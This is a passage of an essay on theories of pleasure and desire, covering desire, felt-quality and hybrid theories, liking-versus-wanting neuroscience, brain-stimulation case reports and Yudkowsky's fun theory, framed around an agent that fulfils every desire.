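The word "want" also has two senses. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes behavioural desire, which is a disposition to act so as to get something, from genuine attraction, which is finding it appealing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, in which a man is longing to go for a walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. With a sinking heart, the man goes to visit. He most wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense, because he chose it, but only the walk attracted him.

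The distinction explains much of the disagreement about wanting what you have. In the behavioural sense, once you are in the bath, all you can try to do is keep the bath going, which is roughly what Massin says. But you can be attracted to something that is already happening, and this is the attitude Heathwood's view requires.

Behavioural desire is also the wrong kind of desire to make anything pleasant. Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug that gives neither pleasure nor pain. The addict wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and always has plenty of the drug. He knows that his desire is fulfilled every day, but gets no pleasure from this.

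A behavioural desire may require very little. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that language agents already have desires, on theories that define desires by what they dispose someone to do. These agents are programs that use a language model to make plans and carry them out. One of them, living in a simulated town, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and went round inviting all the residents. Even if that program wanted a party, saying that it was pleased when its records showed the party taking place would be a big further step. If behavioural desire plus belief were enough for pleasure, its pleasure would follow automatically from wanting the party and believing it was happening.

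But attraction comes and goes, which creates a problem for saturation. In the philosopher Fred Feldman's example, a woman called Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur and is quite sure that she won't be, but she gets no joy from this. Feldman adds that most of us want there to be oxygen, gravity and sunlight, and few of us get any joy from them. Heathwood accepts that the case refutes the simple formula for happiness. He repairs the formula by counting only "warm" desires, which involve attraction, and says that Lois's desire is cold.

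A perfectly reliable agent would make food, health and safety as certain as oxygen is now. People would still want them, but perhaps only coldly, in which case having them would give no pleasure. Heathwood quotes David Hume's remark that uncertainty strengthens the passions. In an extreme case from Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Charlotte wants to watch bossaball, an obscure sport, only while she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. She loses interest as soon as she learns that she will, so an agent that always kept its promises could never please her by granting this desire.

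But being certain of something doesn't always weaken the desire for it. The woman in the bath is certain that she is warm, and the warmth still attracts her. The difference may be that she feels her warmth, whereas Lois only knows that she is safe. If so, a reliable agent would be a much greater threat to people's pleasure in being safe and provided for than to their pleasure in baths or music.

### Getting it and feeling nothing

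The philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared a disappointing prize to a Dead Sea apple, a fruit that turns to dust and ashes when eaten. If people can get exactly what they want and feel nothing, then pleasure can't be the same as wanting what one has.

Many of these cases are easy to answer. The man with the sugary cereal stopped wanting the taste at the first mouthful. An actress who always longed for fame but hates it when it comes now wants to be left alone. In both cases the desire is gone by the time the disappointment sets in.

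Smithies describes a harder case, in which Barbara is depressed but doesn't know it. She is watching a sport in a bar, feels completely numb, and still asks the bartender not to change the channel. She wants to be watching and knows that she is, but she gets no pleasure from it. As Smithies tells the story, Barbara keeps watching in the hope that she will begin to enjoy it. This version doesn't refute Heathwood's view, because she wants to watch for the sake of something else, like the person with the rubbing alcohol.

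Suppose, then, that Barbara just wants to be watching. Heathwood would have to say that her want is cold. Smithies thinks it is warm, because it is the kind of want that would normally make her feel pleased, but her depression prevents this. If a want counts as warm only when it actually produces pleasure, the theory becomes trivial. Heathwood answers that attraction is a basic state of mind, which we can recognise without defining it by pleasure.

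It is hard to see how Barbara could find the match appealing in itself, right now, and not enjoy it at all. That may be because being attracted to a present experience is the same thing as enjoying it. If so, there is as much reason to treat enjoyment as the basic state as there is to treat attraction that way. Smithies treats pleasure as basic and uses it to explain desire, so that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. On this view pleasure doesn't depend on desire, so running out of unmet desires doesn't threaten it.

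### Which comes first

On the desire theory, the taste of a peach is pleasant because people want it, whereas most people would say that they want it because it is pleasant. Philosophers call this a Euthyphro problem, after Plato's dialogue in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

Heathwood can agree with most people that, before the first bite, you want to taste the peach because you expect it to be pleasant. On his view, this means you expect to want the taste while you are having it. During the bite, he has to say that wanting the taste makes it pleasant, which he admits is less intuitive than the reverse. He thinks this is a minor problem, because he has to accept only that if Zoe hadn't wanted to be tasting her peach, its taste wouldn't have been pleasant. That is easy to believe, but his opponents can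 believe it too. They will say that she would have stopped wanting the taste only if it had first stopped being pleasant.

Another of his replies makes the problem worse. Sumner objected that you might want to feel pins and needles because the sensation is interesting, even if it isn't pleasant. Heathwood answers that if you can give a reason for wanting a sensation, you don't want it for its own sake. But "because it's pleasant" looks like a reason too. If it is one, nobody wants pleasant sensations for their own sake, and his definition never applies. He has to say that the reason is circular, which will convince only someone who already accepts the theory.

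The disagreement would matter in practice if an agent could reshape our desires. If it left the sensation of a dentist's drill exactly as it is but made you want to feel it for its own sake, the desire theory implies that you would now find it pleasant. Heathwood accepts a similar result about a researcher who comes to want dizziness for its own sake, and points out that he enjoys a vindaloo that his mother finds painful. But the curry may feel different to the two of them. If Massin is right that pleasantness comes before desire, the agent would have to change how the drill feels to make it pleasant. If it changed only your desires, you would still suffer, even though you wanted the sensation to continue.

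### Pleasures that nobody tries to prolong

Pleasure doesn't seem to always involve wanting an experience to continue. People can enjoy a sneeze without trying to keep it going. A guest at a tasting enjoys a prawn and moves on to the cheese, and someone enjoying a song doesn't want to stay on the second chord.

A defender can reply that other motives sometimes outweigh the wish to continue, as when a diner loves the food but is full. But this reply doesn't work for the song, because a listener enjoying a tune isn't resisting an urge to hold one chord. The tune has to move on for the chord to sound as good as it does.

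This is a serious problem for Brandt, who defined pleasure by the desire for more, but much less so for Heathwood, whose definition requires only that you want the sensation now. Heathwood quotes a case of someone who enjoys the scent of flowers while passing a garden, without sniffing, lingering or wishing to come back, and he agrees that it refutes Brandt's definition. A listener can likewise want to hear one chord now and a different one next, so an agent that took every sign of enjoyment as a request for more of the same would ruin most music.

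But the reply leaves very little of what we usually mean by wanting. The person passing the garden didn't seek out the scent, doesn't try to keep smelling it and won't go back for it. All that remains of the want is that the scent appeals to them while they smell it, and it is hard to say how that differs from the scent feeling good.

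## The view that pleasure is a feeling of its own

On the felt-quality view, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels, whatever the person wants. Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, describes walking along a suburban street when the smell of jasmine suddenly reaches you. The smell seems pleasant before you have had time to form any attitude towards it. If it appeals to you only in the sense that it feels good, we may not need to mention wanting to explain its appeal.

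If pleasure is a feeling of its own, fulfilling every desire can't make it impossible. Pleasure would be like warmth or sweetness, which people can feel whether or not they lack anything, and an agent would only have to keep causing it. But the view implies that all pleasures have something in common in how they feel, and it is hard to say what.

### What a bath, a joke and a proof have in common

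Philosophers call Heathwood's point about the variety of pleasures the heterogeneity problem. It gets harder when the pleasures that are supposed to share a feeling include a hot bath, a good joke and following a proof, which may involve hardly any bodily feeling. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* traces the problem to Henry Sidgwick, who looked for a quality shared by all his pleasures, from the coarsest to the most refined, and found only that he thought of them all as desirable.

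No contemporary defender of the view believes that all pleasures feel exactly alike, though the problem would refute a version that implied this. Tomato soup and miso soup taste very different, but both are salty. The pleasures of a bath and a proof might likewise share one element or aspect while differing in many others.

Bramble thinks pleasant experiences share a distinctive pleasant feeling, usually scattered throughout them in tiny amounts. On his theory, if I enjoy a piece by Bach and you don't, the feeling runs through my experience and is missing from yours. Each trace is too faint to notice on its own, and the traces form different patterns in different pleasures, so we shouldn't expect to spot what sunbathing has in common with a cold beer. Bramble suggests getting some idea of the feeling by thinking of an orgasm, which involves a lot of it at once.

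If the feeling is too faint to find, as this answer claims, it is hard to distinguish from one that isn't there. Bramble's best support is independent evidence that people are poor judges of their own experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes doing the dishes when his wife remarks that he seems angry about it. He examines himself sincerely and finds no anger, but he thinks she is right, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. If people can miss their own anger, their failure to find a feeling common to all pleasures is only weak evidence against one, though it is not evidence that such a feeling exists.

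Other defenders think that pleasures share an aspect. Roger Crisp compares pleasantness to colour. Blue is not at all reddish, but seeing red and seeing blue are both experiences of colour. Bramble objects that the two experiences are alike only in being visual, whereas pleasures come through every sense and through the emotions.

Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness. A symphony, falling rain and birdsong sound different, but we can still rank them by volume. Bramble replies that you stop hearing a tune when its volume reaches zero, but someone who gets bored in the park still experiences sitting there. This shows that loudness was a poor comparison, but some things can lose all of a quality that comes in degrees and still exist, as tea without any sweetness is still tea. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends a version of Kagan's idea in which pleasure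 and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. That would also explain why they are opposites, something the desire theory had seemed better able to explain.

Aaron Smuts holds that pleasures all feel good and that there is little more to say. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, calls this answer both frustrating and intriguing, since we wanted to know what feeling good amounts to. But every theory has to leave something unexplained. Heathwood explains pleasure in terms of attraction, which he also leaves undefined, so Smuts's theory is no worse on this point.

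A talk at AAP (2026), a philosophy conference, argued that the heterogeneity problem seems so strong because people assume they could pick out a shared feeling on its own. But pleasantness may be more like the sadness of a tune, which people can hear clearly but not separately from the notes. The variety of pleasures is therefore more a reason to doubt Bramble's version of the felt-quality view than to give up the view altogether.

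### Feelings that nobody notices

Bramble's main argument against the desire theory borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. Your refrigerator whines, and after some weeks you stop noticing it. When the compressor cuts out, you notice the welcome silence, then a headache, and realise that the noise had been spoiling your days. Haybron concludes that you had been having an unpleasant experience without knowing it. This looks impossible on the desire theory, because you can't want a sensation to stop if you aren't aware of it.

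The example is less conclusive than Bramble thinks. Perhaps the noise gave you an unpleasant headache and a bad temper but was no longer unpleasant itself. Or perhaps the silence was glorious only by contrast. We would need a way to tell an unpleasant sound that nobody notices from an unnoticed sound with unpleasant effects, and Bramble doesn't offer one.

If Bramble is right, though, fulfilling every desire could leave a good deal of suffering in place, because you would never ask an agent to stop a noise you weren't aware of. He calls this unnoticed suffering "suffering by stealth", and he imagines that an ageing person suddenly moved into a younger body would discover how much of it had built up.

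Pleasures can go unnoticed too. Bramble quotes a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never thought about his sense of smell until he lost it. He then enjoyed life much less, because he had always been smelling people, books, the city and the spring in the background. He would probably not have thought to ask for these smells, so an agent that acted only on his requests might have let them disappear.

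### Combining feeling and attitude

Another objection, from J. N. Findlay, is that the felt-quality view makes it an accident that we like pleasure. If pleasure is one quality of experience among others, there could be aliens who were indifferent to it and cared only about seeing yellow. But such aliens seem stranger than people with unusual tastes. If people could be wholly indifferent to pleasure, a desire-fulfilling agent could fill their lives with it and apparently do them no good.

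Bramble adopts Irwin Goldstein's reply that we seek pleasure because we recognise that it is good. If so, the aliens would be failing to see that it is good, or failing to care. Bramble says that there is no explanation of why this feeling should be good when the smell of jasmine is not, and that none is needed. A critic will feel that this leaves out the explanation they were asking for.

Hybrid theories combine feeling with attitude. Lin (2020), in *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure*, argues that an experience can be a pleasure both because of how it feels and because of the person's favourable attitude, provided that the attitude itself feels a certain way. On this view, Barbara, the depressed woman who wants to be watching the match but feels numb, gets no pleasure because her favourable attitude lacks the right feel. The view also helps explain why people are drawn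 to pleasure, since being drawn is part of what pleasure is.

A drawback of the hybrid view is that the heterogeneity problem returns on a smaller scale. If someone enjoys a bath and then a proof, their attitudes to the two must feel alike in some respect, and it isn't obvious that they do. Lin can accept this because he argues separately that even an especially serious version of the problem doesn't refute felt-quality views. But a desire theorist who adopts the hybrid can no longer use the variety of pleasures as an objection to other theories.

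*An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* proposes a looser connection between pleasure and desire. An experience is pleasant if and only if it disposes us to desire it because of how it feels, but we need not actually desire it. Bramble mentions an ascetic who knows that he would enjoy a warm bath on a cold day but thinks such pleasures worthless and has no motivation to take one. On this theory, the bath could still be pleasant for him, as long as its warmth would tend to attract him and his principles block the desire.

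Neither hybrid requires an unmet want, so on both, pleasure still makes sense once every desire is fulfilled. Lin's version requires that people actually keep having warm attitudes to what they are experiencing, and an agent that removed wants too thoroughly might remove these attitudes as well. The looser version requires only that people could still be drawn to how things feel, even if they were too absorbed in the music to want anything.

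### Pleasure as a reading of value

The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2024) thinks pleasure is more like a perception. He writes that when you enjoy a ripe strawberry, the pleasure represents the taste as good to some degree, and this makes eating more seem worthwhile. This goodness is adaptive value, or roughly what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, argues from how the brain makes choices that pleasure represents adaptive value. The brain quickly appraises whether something new or remembered is good or bad for the organism, and pleasure or displeasure results. Pleasure therefore carries information about adaptive value, which makes it useful for deciding and learning. On the leading theories of mental representation, a signal represents what it carries information about if carrying that information explains the signal's role. Someone enjoying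 a strawberry needs no concept of value for their pleasure to represent it, just as you can see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting them.

According to imperativism, a rival theory, pleasure is the command "more of this!" and displeasure is the command "less of this!". Carruthers objects that people can't help staring at a gruesome accident. If their displeasure were a command to have less of the experience, they ought to look away, whereas it makes sense to attend to something bad to learn about it. An imperativist could reply that curiosity overrides the command, so the example counts against the theory but doesn't refute it.

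On Carruthers's account, people would still feel pleasure if a perfectly reliable agent fulfilled their every desire. Suppose you are about to eat an apple. Your brain predicts how pleasant it will be, and if the apple turns out better or worse than predicted, your brain adjusts the value it has stored for apples. If the apple is exactly as good as predicted, your brain learns nothing new about the value of apples. You still enjoy the apple, because pleasure is the value you experience, not the difference between that value and the prediction. On Schroeder's theory, by contrast, people would get no pleasure from an agent that never did better than they expected.

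To keep you feeling pleasure, an agent would have to keep giving your appraisal system things to rate highly. We value some of these innately, such as eating when hungry, orgasm, and signs that other people like or admire us, and learn to value others. Carruthers also counts achieving a goal or seeing signs of progress towards one. An agent that finished every project the moment you thought of it would let you achieve goals but not see progress towards them, and an agent that prevented you from forming goals would remove both sources of pleasure.

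If pleasure is a perception of value, it could become very inaccurate without becoming any less pleasant. In a world where nobody could starve, a strawberry would do very little for anyone's survival, so the pleasure of eating it might misrepresent its value. But eating it could still be as pleasant as before, in the same way that saccharin tastes sweet even though it isn't sugar.

Like Smithies, Carruthers explains desire in terms of pleasure. In *Pleasure and Desire*, to desire something is to represent it with pleasure as part of the representation, as when you picture a slice of cake and the picture itself is slightly enjoyable. This view easily allows pleasure without desire, but it would make desire without any pleasure puzzling.

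### Liking without wanting

Neuroscientists have tried to separate pleasure from desire. They call the pleasure taken in a reward "liking" and the motivational pull towards it "wanting". Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan, the leading figure in this work, first had to find out what rats enjoy.

How much a rat eats is a poor guide to how much it likes the food, because eating also depends on wanting. Berridge instead puts a liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube, so that the rat doesn't have to approach or choose it, and films the rat's face. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and sometimes lick their paws after tasting sugar, and they gape and shake their heads after tasting something bitter. Human babies make similar faces.

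These reactions match what people say about their own pleasure surprisingly well. Rats respond more favourably to sugar when they are hungry. They gape at water saltier than the sea, but lick their lips at it when they are short of salt. People short of salt also report that it tastes good.

Berridge and his colleagues then used a poison to destroy almost all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that drive them towards rewards. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many people still think of as the source of pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them by tube. But when sugar reached their mouths, their faces showed as much liking as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food and were harder to distract, but they showed no stronger signs of liking it.

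The depleted rats are the best animal evidence for pleasure without wanting. The mice still liked the food, so they show only that wanting can grow without pleasure growing too.

A facial reaction isn't itself a feeling, however. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats still lick at sugar and gape at bitter tastes after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the higher parts of the brain, and it is doubtful that these rats enjoy anything. So the human results are important even though there are few of them. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes studies in which drugs or special diets reduced people's dopamine signalling. The participants reported less desire for more of a food or drug, but rated its pleasure as highly as before.

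If dopamine doesn't produce liking, something else must. Berridge's group has found several "hedonic hotspots", small patches of brain tissue where certain drugs increase liking reactions. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuit they form as smaller and more fragile than the system for wanting, and suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

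Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, identified another hedonic hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the brain that receives signals about smell. They injected rats with tiny amounts of one of three drugs or a harmless fluid, and 25 minutes later ran a weak sugar solution into their mouths for a minute. In the 13 rats injected in the inner part of the region, liking reactions rose to 173 per cent of their usual number with an opioid, 183 per cent with orexin, a peptide, and 198 per cent with muscimol, which quietens nerve cells. In the 12 rats injected a millimetre or two further out, none of the drugs increased liking reactions, and the opioid reduced them to 61 per cent of their usual number.

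The drugs had no visible effect before the sugar was given. They made its taste more pleasant, but didn't seem to produce pleasure on their own. If human brains work the same way, an agent couldn't keep people happy just by stimulating their hotspots; it would also have to give them something to enjoy.

Murata and Berridge suggest that the hotspots work together as a network, but their evidence is weaker. The opioid appeared to increase activity in two other hotspots, but neither increase remained significant after they corrected for comparing 22 brain regions.

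None of this settles which theory of pleasure is right. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes pleasure as a gloss the brain paints onto sensation, which fits the felt-quality view. Carruthers rejects the gloss, and can say that the drugs make the brain overestimate how good the sugar is. Brain scans don't settle the question either. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reports that very different human pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuits. This makes it more plausible that a bath and a proof have something in common, but two experiences can use the same circuit without feeling alike.

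The desire theory also survives. Berridge's "wanting" is a pull towards a reward, which is close to what Heathwood calls behavioural desire, and Heathwood never claimed that behavioural desire makes anything pleasant. A rat that won't cross its cage for sugar might still find the taste appealing once the sugar is in its mouth. Heathwood could even say that by attraction he meant liking, which would make his theory hard to distinguish from Lin's.

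The relief view fits the evidence less well. If hunger were mainly an unpleasant state that food removes, we would expect little pleasure from eating when we weren't hungry. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* argues that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive and more enjoyable. People also eat cake when they are full, and the 2026 review *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* reports that the effect of tasty food is sometimes strongest then.

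According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), we normally want things because of their reward value, and the exceptions, where liking and wanting separate, tend to involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. Most of the evidence above fits this description, since it comes from poisons, drugs and altered genes. One clear case is still enough to show that pleasure without wanting is possible, but if such cases are exceptions, this suggests that an agent that gave people what they wanted would usually please them.

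Addiction is an exception. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, another 2026 review, notes that sensitised wanting can drive people to seek a drug even when they like it less than they did. An agent that tried to satisfy this wanting would keep supplying the drug while the person got less and less from it. Carruthers can explain this because he thinks desires also include an automatic urge to act, separate from the pleasure in them. But if the urge can drive behaviour on its own, much of what an agent would observe as desire may have little pleasure in it.

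A 2026 brain-imaging study, *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, fits the distinction but can't confirm it. The nucleus accumbens responded most to food cues when people were about to accept what was on offer, while part of the prefrontal cortex responded most when they received juice. Because nobody asked them how much they enjoyed the juice, the study separates expecting a reward from getting one, but doesn't show pleasure without desire or desire without pleasure.

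### Rats and patients with electrodes

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats with an electrode in a certain part of the brain would repeatedly press a lever to switch on the current. Sizer writes that the rats preferred this to food, water, sex and caring for their young, and would have starved if nobody had removed them. Olds and Milner thought they had found a pleasure centre.

The rats acted as if they wanted the current, but their pressing doesn't show that they enjoyed it. People also scratch a mosquito bite repeatedly without much enjoyment. Later evidence points towards wanting. Sizer notes that activity in the dopamine pathways rises before an animal reaches its goal and drops just before it gets there, so the timing doesn't fit enjoyment. And when Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to make rats eat, the rats showed no more liking for sugar than usual, and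 if anything more disgust. Olds and Milner's experiment measured only one of the two, so it doesn't show that pleasure can occur without desire or desire without pleasure.

Human patients can say how brain stimulation feels. The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients at Tulane University in the 1950s, in a programme that Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* calls controversial. His best-known patient, a young man identified as B-19, pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath reported that the man felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, but Berridge has questioned how much pleasure there was. The man described sexual arousal and a strong urge to press again, but the stimulation never brought him to orgasm. He probably felt some pleasure along with a great deal of desire, so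 his case doesn't show that either can occur without the other.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a more disturbing case in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she found that it could also produce erotic sensations. She began stimulating herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. Granting each of her wishes as it came would have been a terrible way to look after her. Her desire had clearly outgrown the pleasure she got from the device, but she did report pleasure, so this isn't a pure case of desire without pleasure either.

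In other patients, pleasure seems to come first. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man who rated his mood while doctors adjusted his electrodes, using a scale where lower scores are better. He was calm at first and scored 51. When the doctors added current on the left side, he immediately became ecstatic, paced the room, grabbed an examiner by the leg and swung his arms as if conducting an orchestra. His score fell to −4, then rose to 46 when they restored the original settings.

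He hadn't craved the current beforehand, and nothing suggests that it relieved a craving. The case is therefore good evidence that pleasure doesn't need a prior want. Results like this encourage the philosopher David Pearce, who hopes to raise everyone's mood permanently. But the case isn't evidence that pleasure can occur without any desire, because the man also reported more impulsivity during the stimulation and may have very much wanted to feel as he did.

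Stimulation can also change what a person enjoys. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old man who suddenly developed a taste for Johnny Cash after doctors began stimulating his nucleus accumbens. He began both to want to hear the songs and to enjoy them, which is close to what a reshaping agent would bring about. A desire theorist would say the current made him want to be hearing Cash, which made the songs pleasant, while a felt-quality theorist would say it made the songs feel good and he wanted them for that reason.

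Stimulating the same region doesn't reliably bring pleasure back to people who have lost it. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that about half the patients in small studies improved overall, but that an early study found no significant change on questions about symptoms such as the inability to feel.

In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a patient whose request bears most directly on the case of an agent that has fulfilled every desire. He was a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and he too had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. When his doctor tested different strengths of current, a high setting made him overwhelmingly happy, and he said it was too much. They agreed on a lower setting at which he felt well. Before going home, he asked the doctor to turn it up a little so he would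 feel a bit happier, and the doctor refused.

His pleasure and his desire were both intact, so his case doesn't show that one can exist without the other. Unlike the woman with the dial, he didn't seem to be driven by a craving. He had tried several levels of happiness, rejected one as excessive, and calmly preferred another to the one he had. He felt well but still wanted to feel better. An agent that fulfilled his desires would have turned the current up, and would then have had to check whether he asked for another increase the next day.

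## Fun theory: enjoyment from novelty, challenge and one's own effort

In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky's test is what an ordinary day is like long afterwards, so it isn't enough that turning up the current would probably have pleased the patient that evening. Suppose an agent tells a tired nurse that she will never have to work again. The first hour is marvellous. On an ordinary day three months later, she has caught up on her sleep, the agent has done the cooking, cleaning and repairs, and she has to find something to do with her time.

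Yudkowsky warns against filling the days of an agent who has fulfilled every desire with things that people merely think they should enjoy, such as the endless hymns of the Christian heaven. He suggests that she needs things to learn and problems worth solving. She should be able to tackle them with her own abilities, and no vastly superior mind nearby should make her efforts pointless.

### Novelty and the table legs

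Yudkowsky opens his post *Complex Novelty* with a contented character who horrifies him, Peer from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer lives as software, and a program gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written over three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. He now makes table legs, and has finished 162,329 of them and is eager to reach 200,000.

Yudkowsky could see himself carving one table leg, if he could learn something non-obvious from it. But Peer learns nothing from his latest leg that he hadn't already learned from the others. An activity is novel to you, in this sense, if you can learn something from it that you haven't yet learned. A difference from what came before isn't enough. Every piece of wood has its own grain, and a designer could change the colours in a video game each time you played it, but neither would give you much to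 think about.

Yudkowsky writes that "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun". Someone new to the Rubik's Cube, for example, can discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. As a child, Yudkowsky struggled for months with a cube that was unsolvable because somebody had reassembled it wrongly. Solving a second scrambled cube may still be fun, but the person can't learn those ideas again, and they probably won't learn anything as deep from a larger cube.

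The problems that are fun for a particular mind lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind improves, some problems become too easy, while others that used to be hopeless become merely very hard. Clever people therefore don't necessarily have less fun, even though they learn faster and exhaust a given set of lessons sooner. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer should make himself stupid enough to find every table leg an exciting challenge, but a chimpanzee can't learn the cube's deeper lessons. This doesn't settle whether the supply of fun problems could last forever.

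Peer himself isn't bored, because he modified his own mind to find the work fascinating, and on almost any theory of pleasure he gets a great deal of it. Yudkowsky objects that carving table legs is not a worthy use of a human-level intelligence. That is a judgement about what is worth enjoying, and it needs a different defence from the prediction that the nurse will be bored by Christmas.

### Fun as progress in compression

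The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a formal account of a similar idea in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). To compress something is to find a shorter description from which you can recover all of it. On Schmidhuber's account, an experience is interesting while you are discovering how to describe it more briefly:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

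Both lengths describe the same experiences. Only the learner's understanding of them has changed.

Suppose you listen to 1,000 notes, each either high or low. Recording every note separately takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that writing down an instruction such as "repeat this twenty times" takes 20 bits.

| What you hear | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One note 1,000 times, which you recognise at once | 21 | 21 | 0 |
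| Notes chosen by tossing a coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A random-sounding 50-note tune played 20 times, when you first notice that it repeats | 1,000 | 70 | 930 |
| The same recording the next day | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| A different 50-note tune played 20 times, now that you listen for repeats | 70 | 70 | 0 |

You can learn nothing more from the single note and nothing at all from the coin tosses. The tune is rewarding only once. The last row is like the second Rubik's Cube, because the notes are new but you learn the same thing from them.

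The game designer Raph Koster (2008), in *Fun in class, in sex?*, describes a doubt people have some time after deciding that all fun comes from mastering skills. If it does, why don't students try to get top marks in every class, just for fun? Schmidhuber's formula may partly explain why they don't. To a student in a badly taught history class, the dates may be like the coin tosses, which you can memorise but not simplify.

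Koster's other example is sex, which is fun without requiring much mastery, so the formula explains it less well. Yudkowsky can reply that the formula needn't cover every kind of fun, because *Singularity Fun Theory* offers solving complex, novel problems as a sufficient definition of fun and allows that there may be other kinds. One inexhaustible kind would be enough to answer the objection that eternal life must be dull. But he can't give this reply and also say that whatever teaches us nothing is boring, which he comes close to saying later.

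Compression progress isn't sufficient for fun either. Suppose someone scrambles a string of 1,000 ones with a secret 128-bit key, using a method the learner knows. The result looks like coin tosses. Once the key is revealed, the learner can describe the whole string in about 150 bits, a gain of about 850 bits. A machine that pursued only this reward could spend eternity scrambling and unscrambling ones, which is no better than making table legs. The reward is also a training signal, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the learner feels anything.

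Still, Schmidhuber's formula shows how enjoyment could grow without relieving a lack. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, getting hungry cancels out the reward of eating. Schmidhuber's formula compares two descriptions of the same experiences, so hearing an unfamiliar tune doesn't count as a loss. You can gain 930 bits from it without first losing 930 bits, then move on to a tune with a different kind of pattern.

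### Boredom and the paperclip maximiser

Yudkowsky exempts the lowest and highest levels of activity from the rule that we ought to be bored by whatever teaches us nothing, since otherwise we ought to be bored by breathing. The lowest level includes processes like breathing and cell division, which we can't help repeating and which support everything else we do. The highest level includes very general activities such as thinking, which stay the same in outline but allow an immense variety of thoughts. A physicist who got bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence, and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet message board, would be bored with the wrong thing. She should look for novelty in the problems she works on.

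He admits to a small, unreasonable fear about the highest level, that a person who fully understood intelligence might feel that every problem was the same problem. Similarly, a conscious chess program might find every game new until it could watch its own code and saw the same routines running each time. He doesn't expect this to happen to people, because he already knows roughly what the brain does when it learns, and he still enjoys learning.

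These exemptions describe how boredom should work in the long run. Yudkowsky thinks our actual boredom probably responds to cruder cues, such as how predictable an experience is and how much effort it seems to take.

An intelligent being would not necessarily get bored, even though trying new things is so useful. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first, it puts a lot of resources into researching better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As the improvements get smaller, it does less research and makes more paperclips, until eventually it just repeats the best method it has found. It explored because exploring led to more paperclips, so it has no reason to continue once exploring stops helping.

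People who are certain they have found the best restaurant in town still want to eat somewhere else occasionally. Boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but we now want novelty for its own sake, much as people want sex even when they are using contraception. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who lack this desire and spend forever playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made, while unconscious machines search for a better one.

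A reader objected that the maximiser would have a whole galaxy to experiment with, so it would keep exploring for a very long time. That's probably right, but it affects only how long the interesting period lasts. The maximiser would still give up variety as soon as variety meant making fewer paperclips.

The example is a good reason to think that a mind could be perfectly rational and never get bored, but a weaker reason for us to keep our own boredom. Some readers of Yudkowsky's posts would rather ask a reshaping agent to remove their boredom than have it rearrange the universe to keep them entertained. Yudkowsky says he doesn't want to become a happy blob, which is an excellent reason for an agent not to turn him into one, but not a reason for it to refuse someone who wants to become one.

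### Games that are too easy

The nurse could spend her free Tuesday playing computer games. Good games take effort, so somebody might write a program to play the difficult parts for her, but it would be simpler to leave those parts out. Yudkowsky follows this reasoning to its end, where she sits forever in front of a screen that says "YOU WIN". If she wanted the game at all, she wanted some of the work in it. He concludes that a good future would remove drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than remove everything difficult.

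The time people spend on games is uncertain evidence that they enjoy challenge. One reader had played the online game World of Warcraft for just over 1,000 hours in three years, despite being fairly wealthy and fit enough for almost any other hobby. The reader attributed this to the game's clear goals and steady trickle of rewards, which seemed "akin to wireheading". If that is why people play, much gaming may have more to do with wanting the next reward than with enjoying a challenge.

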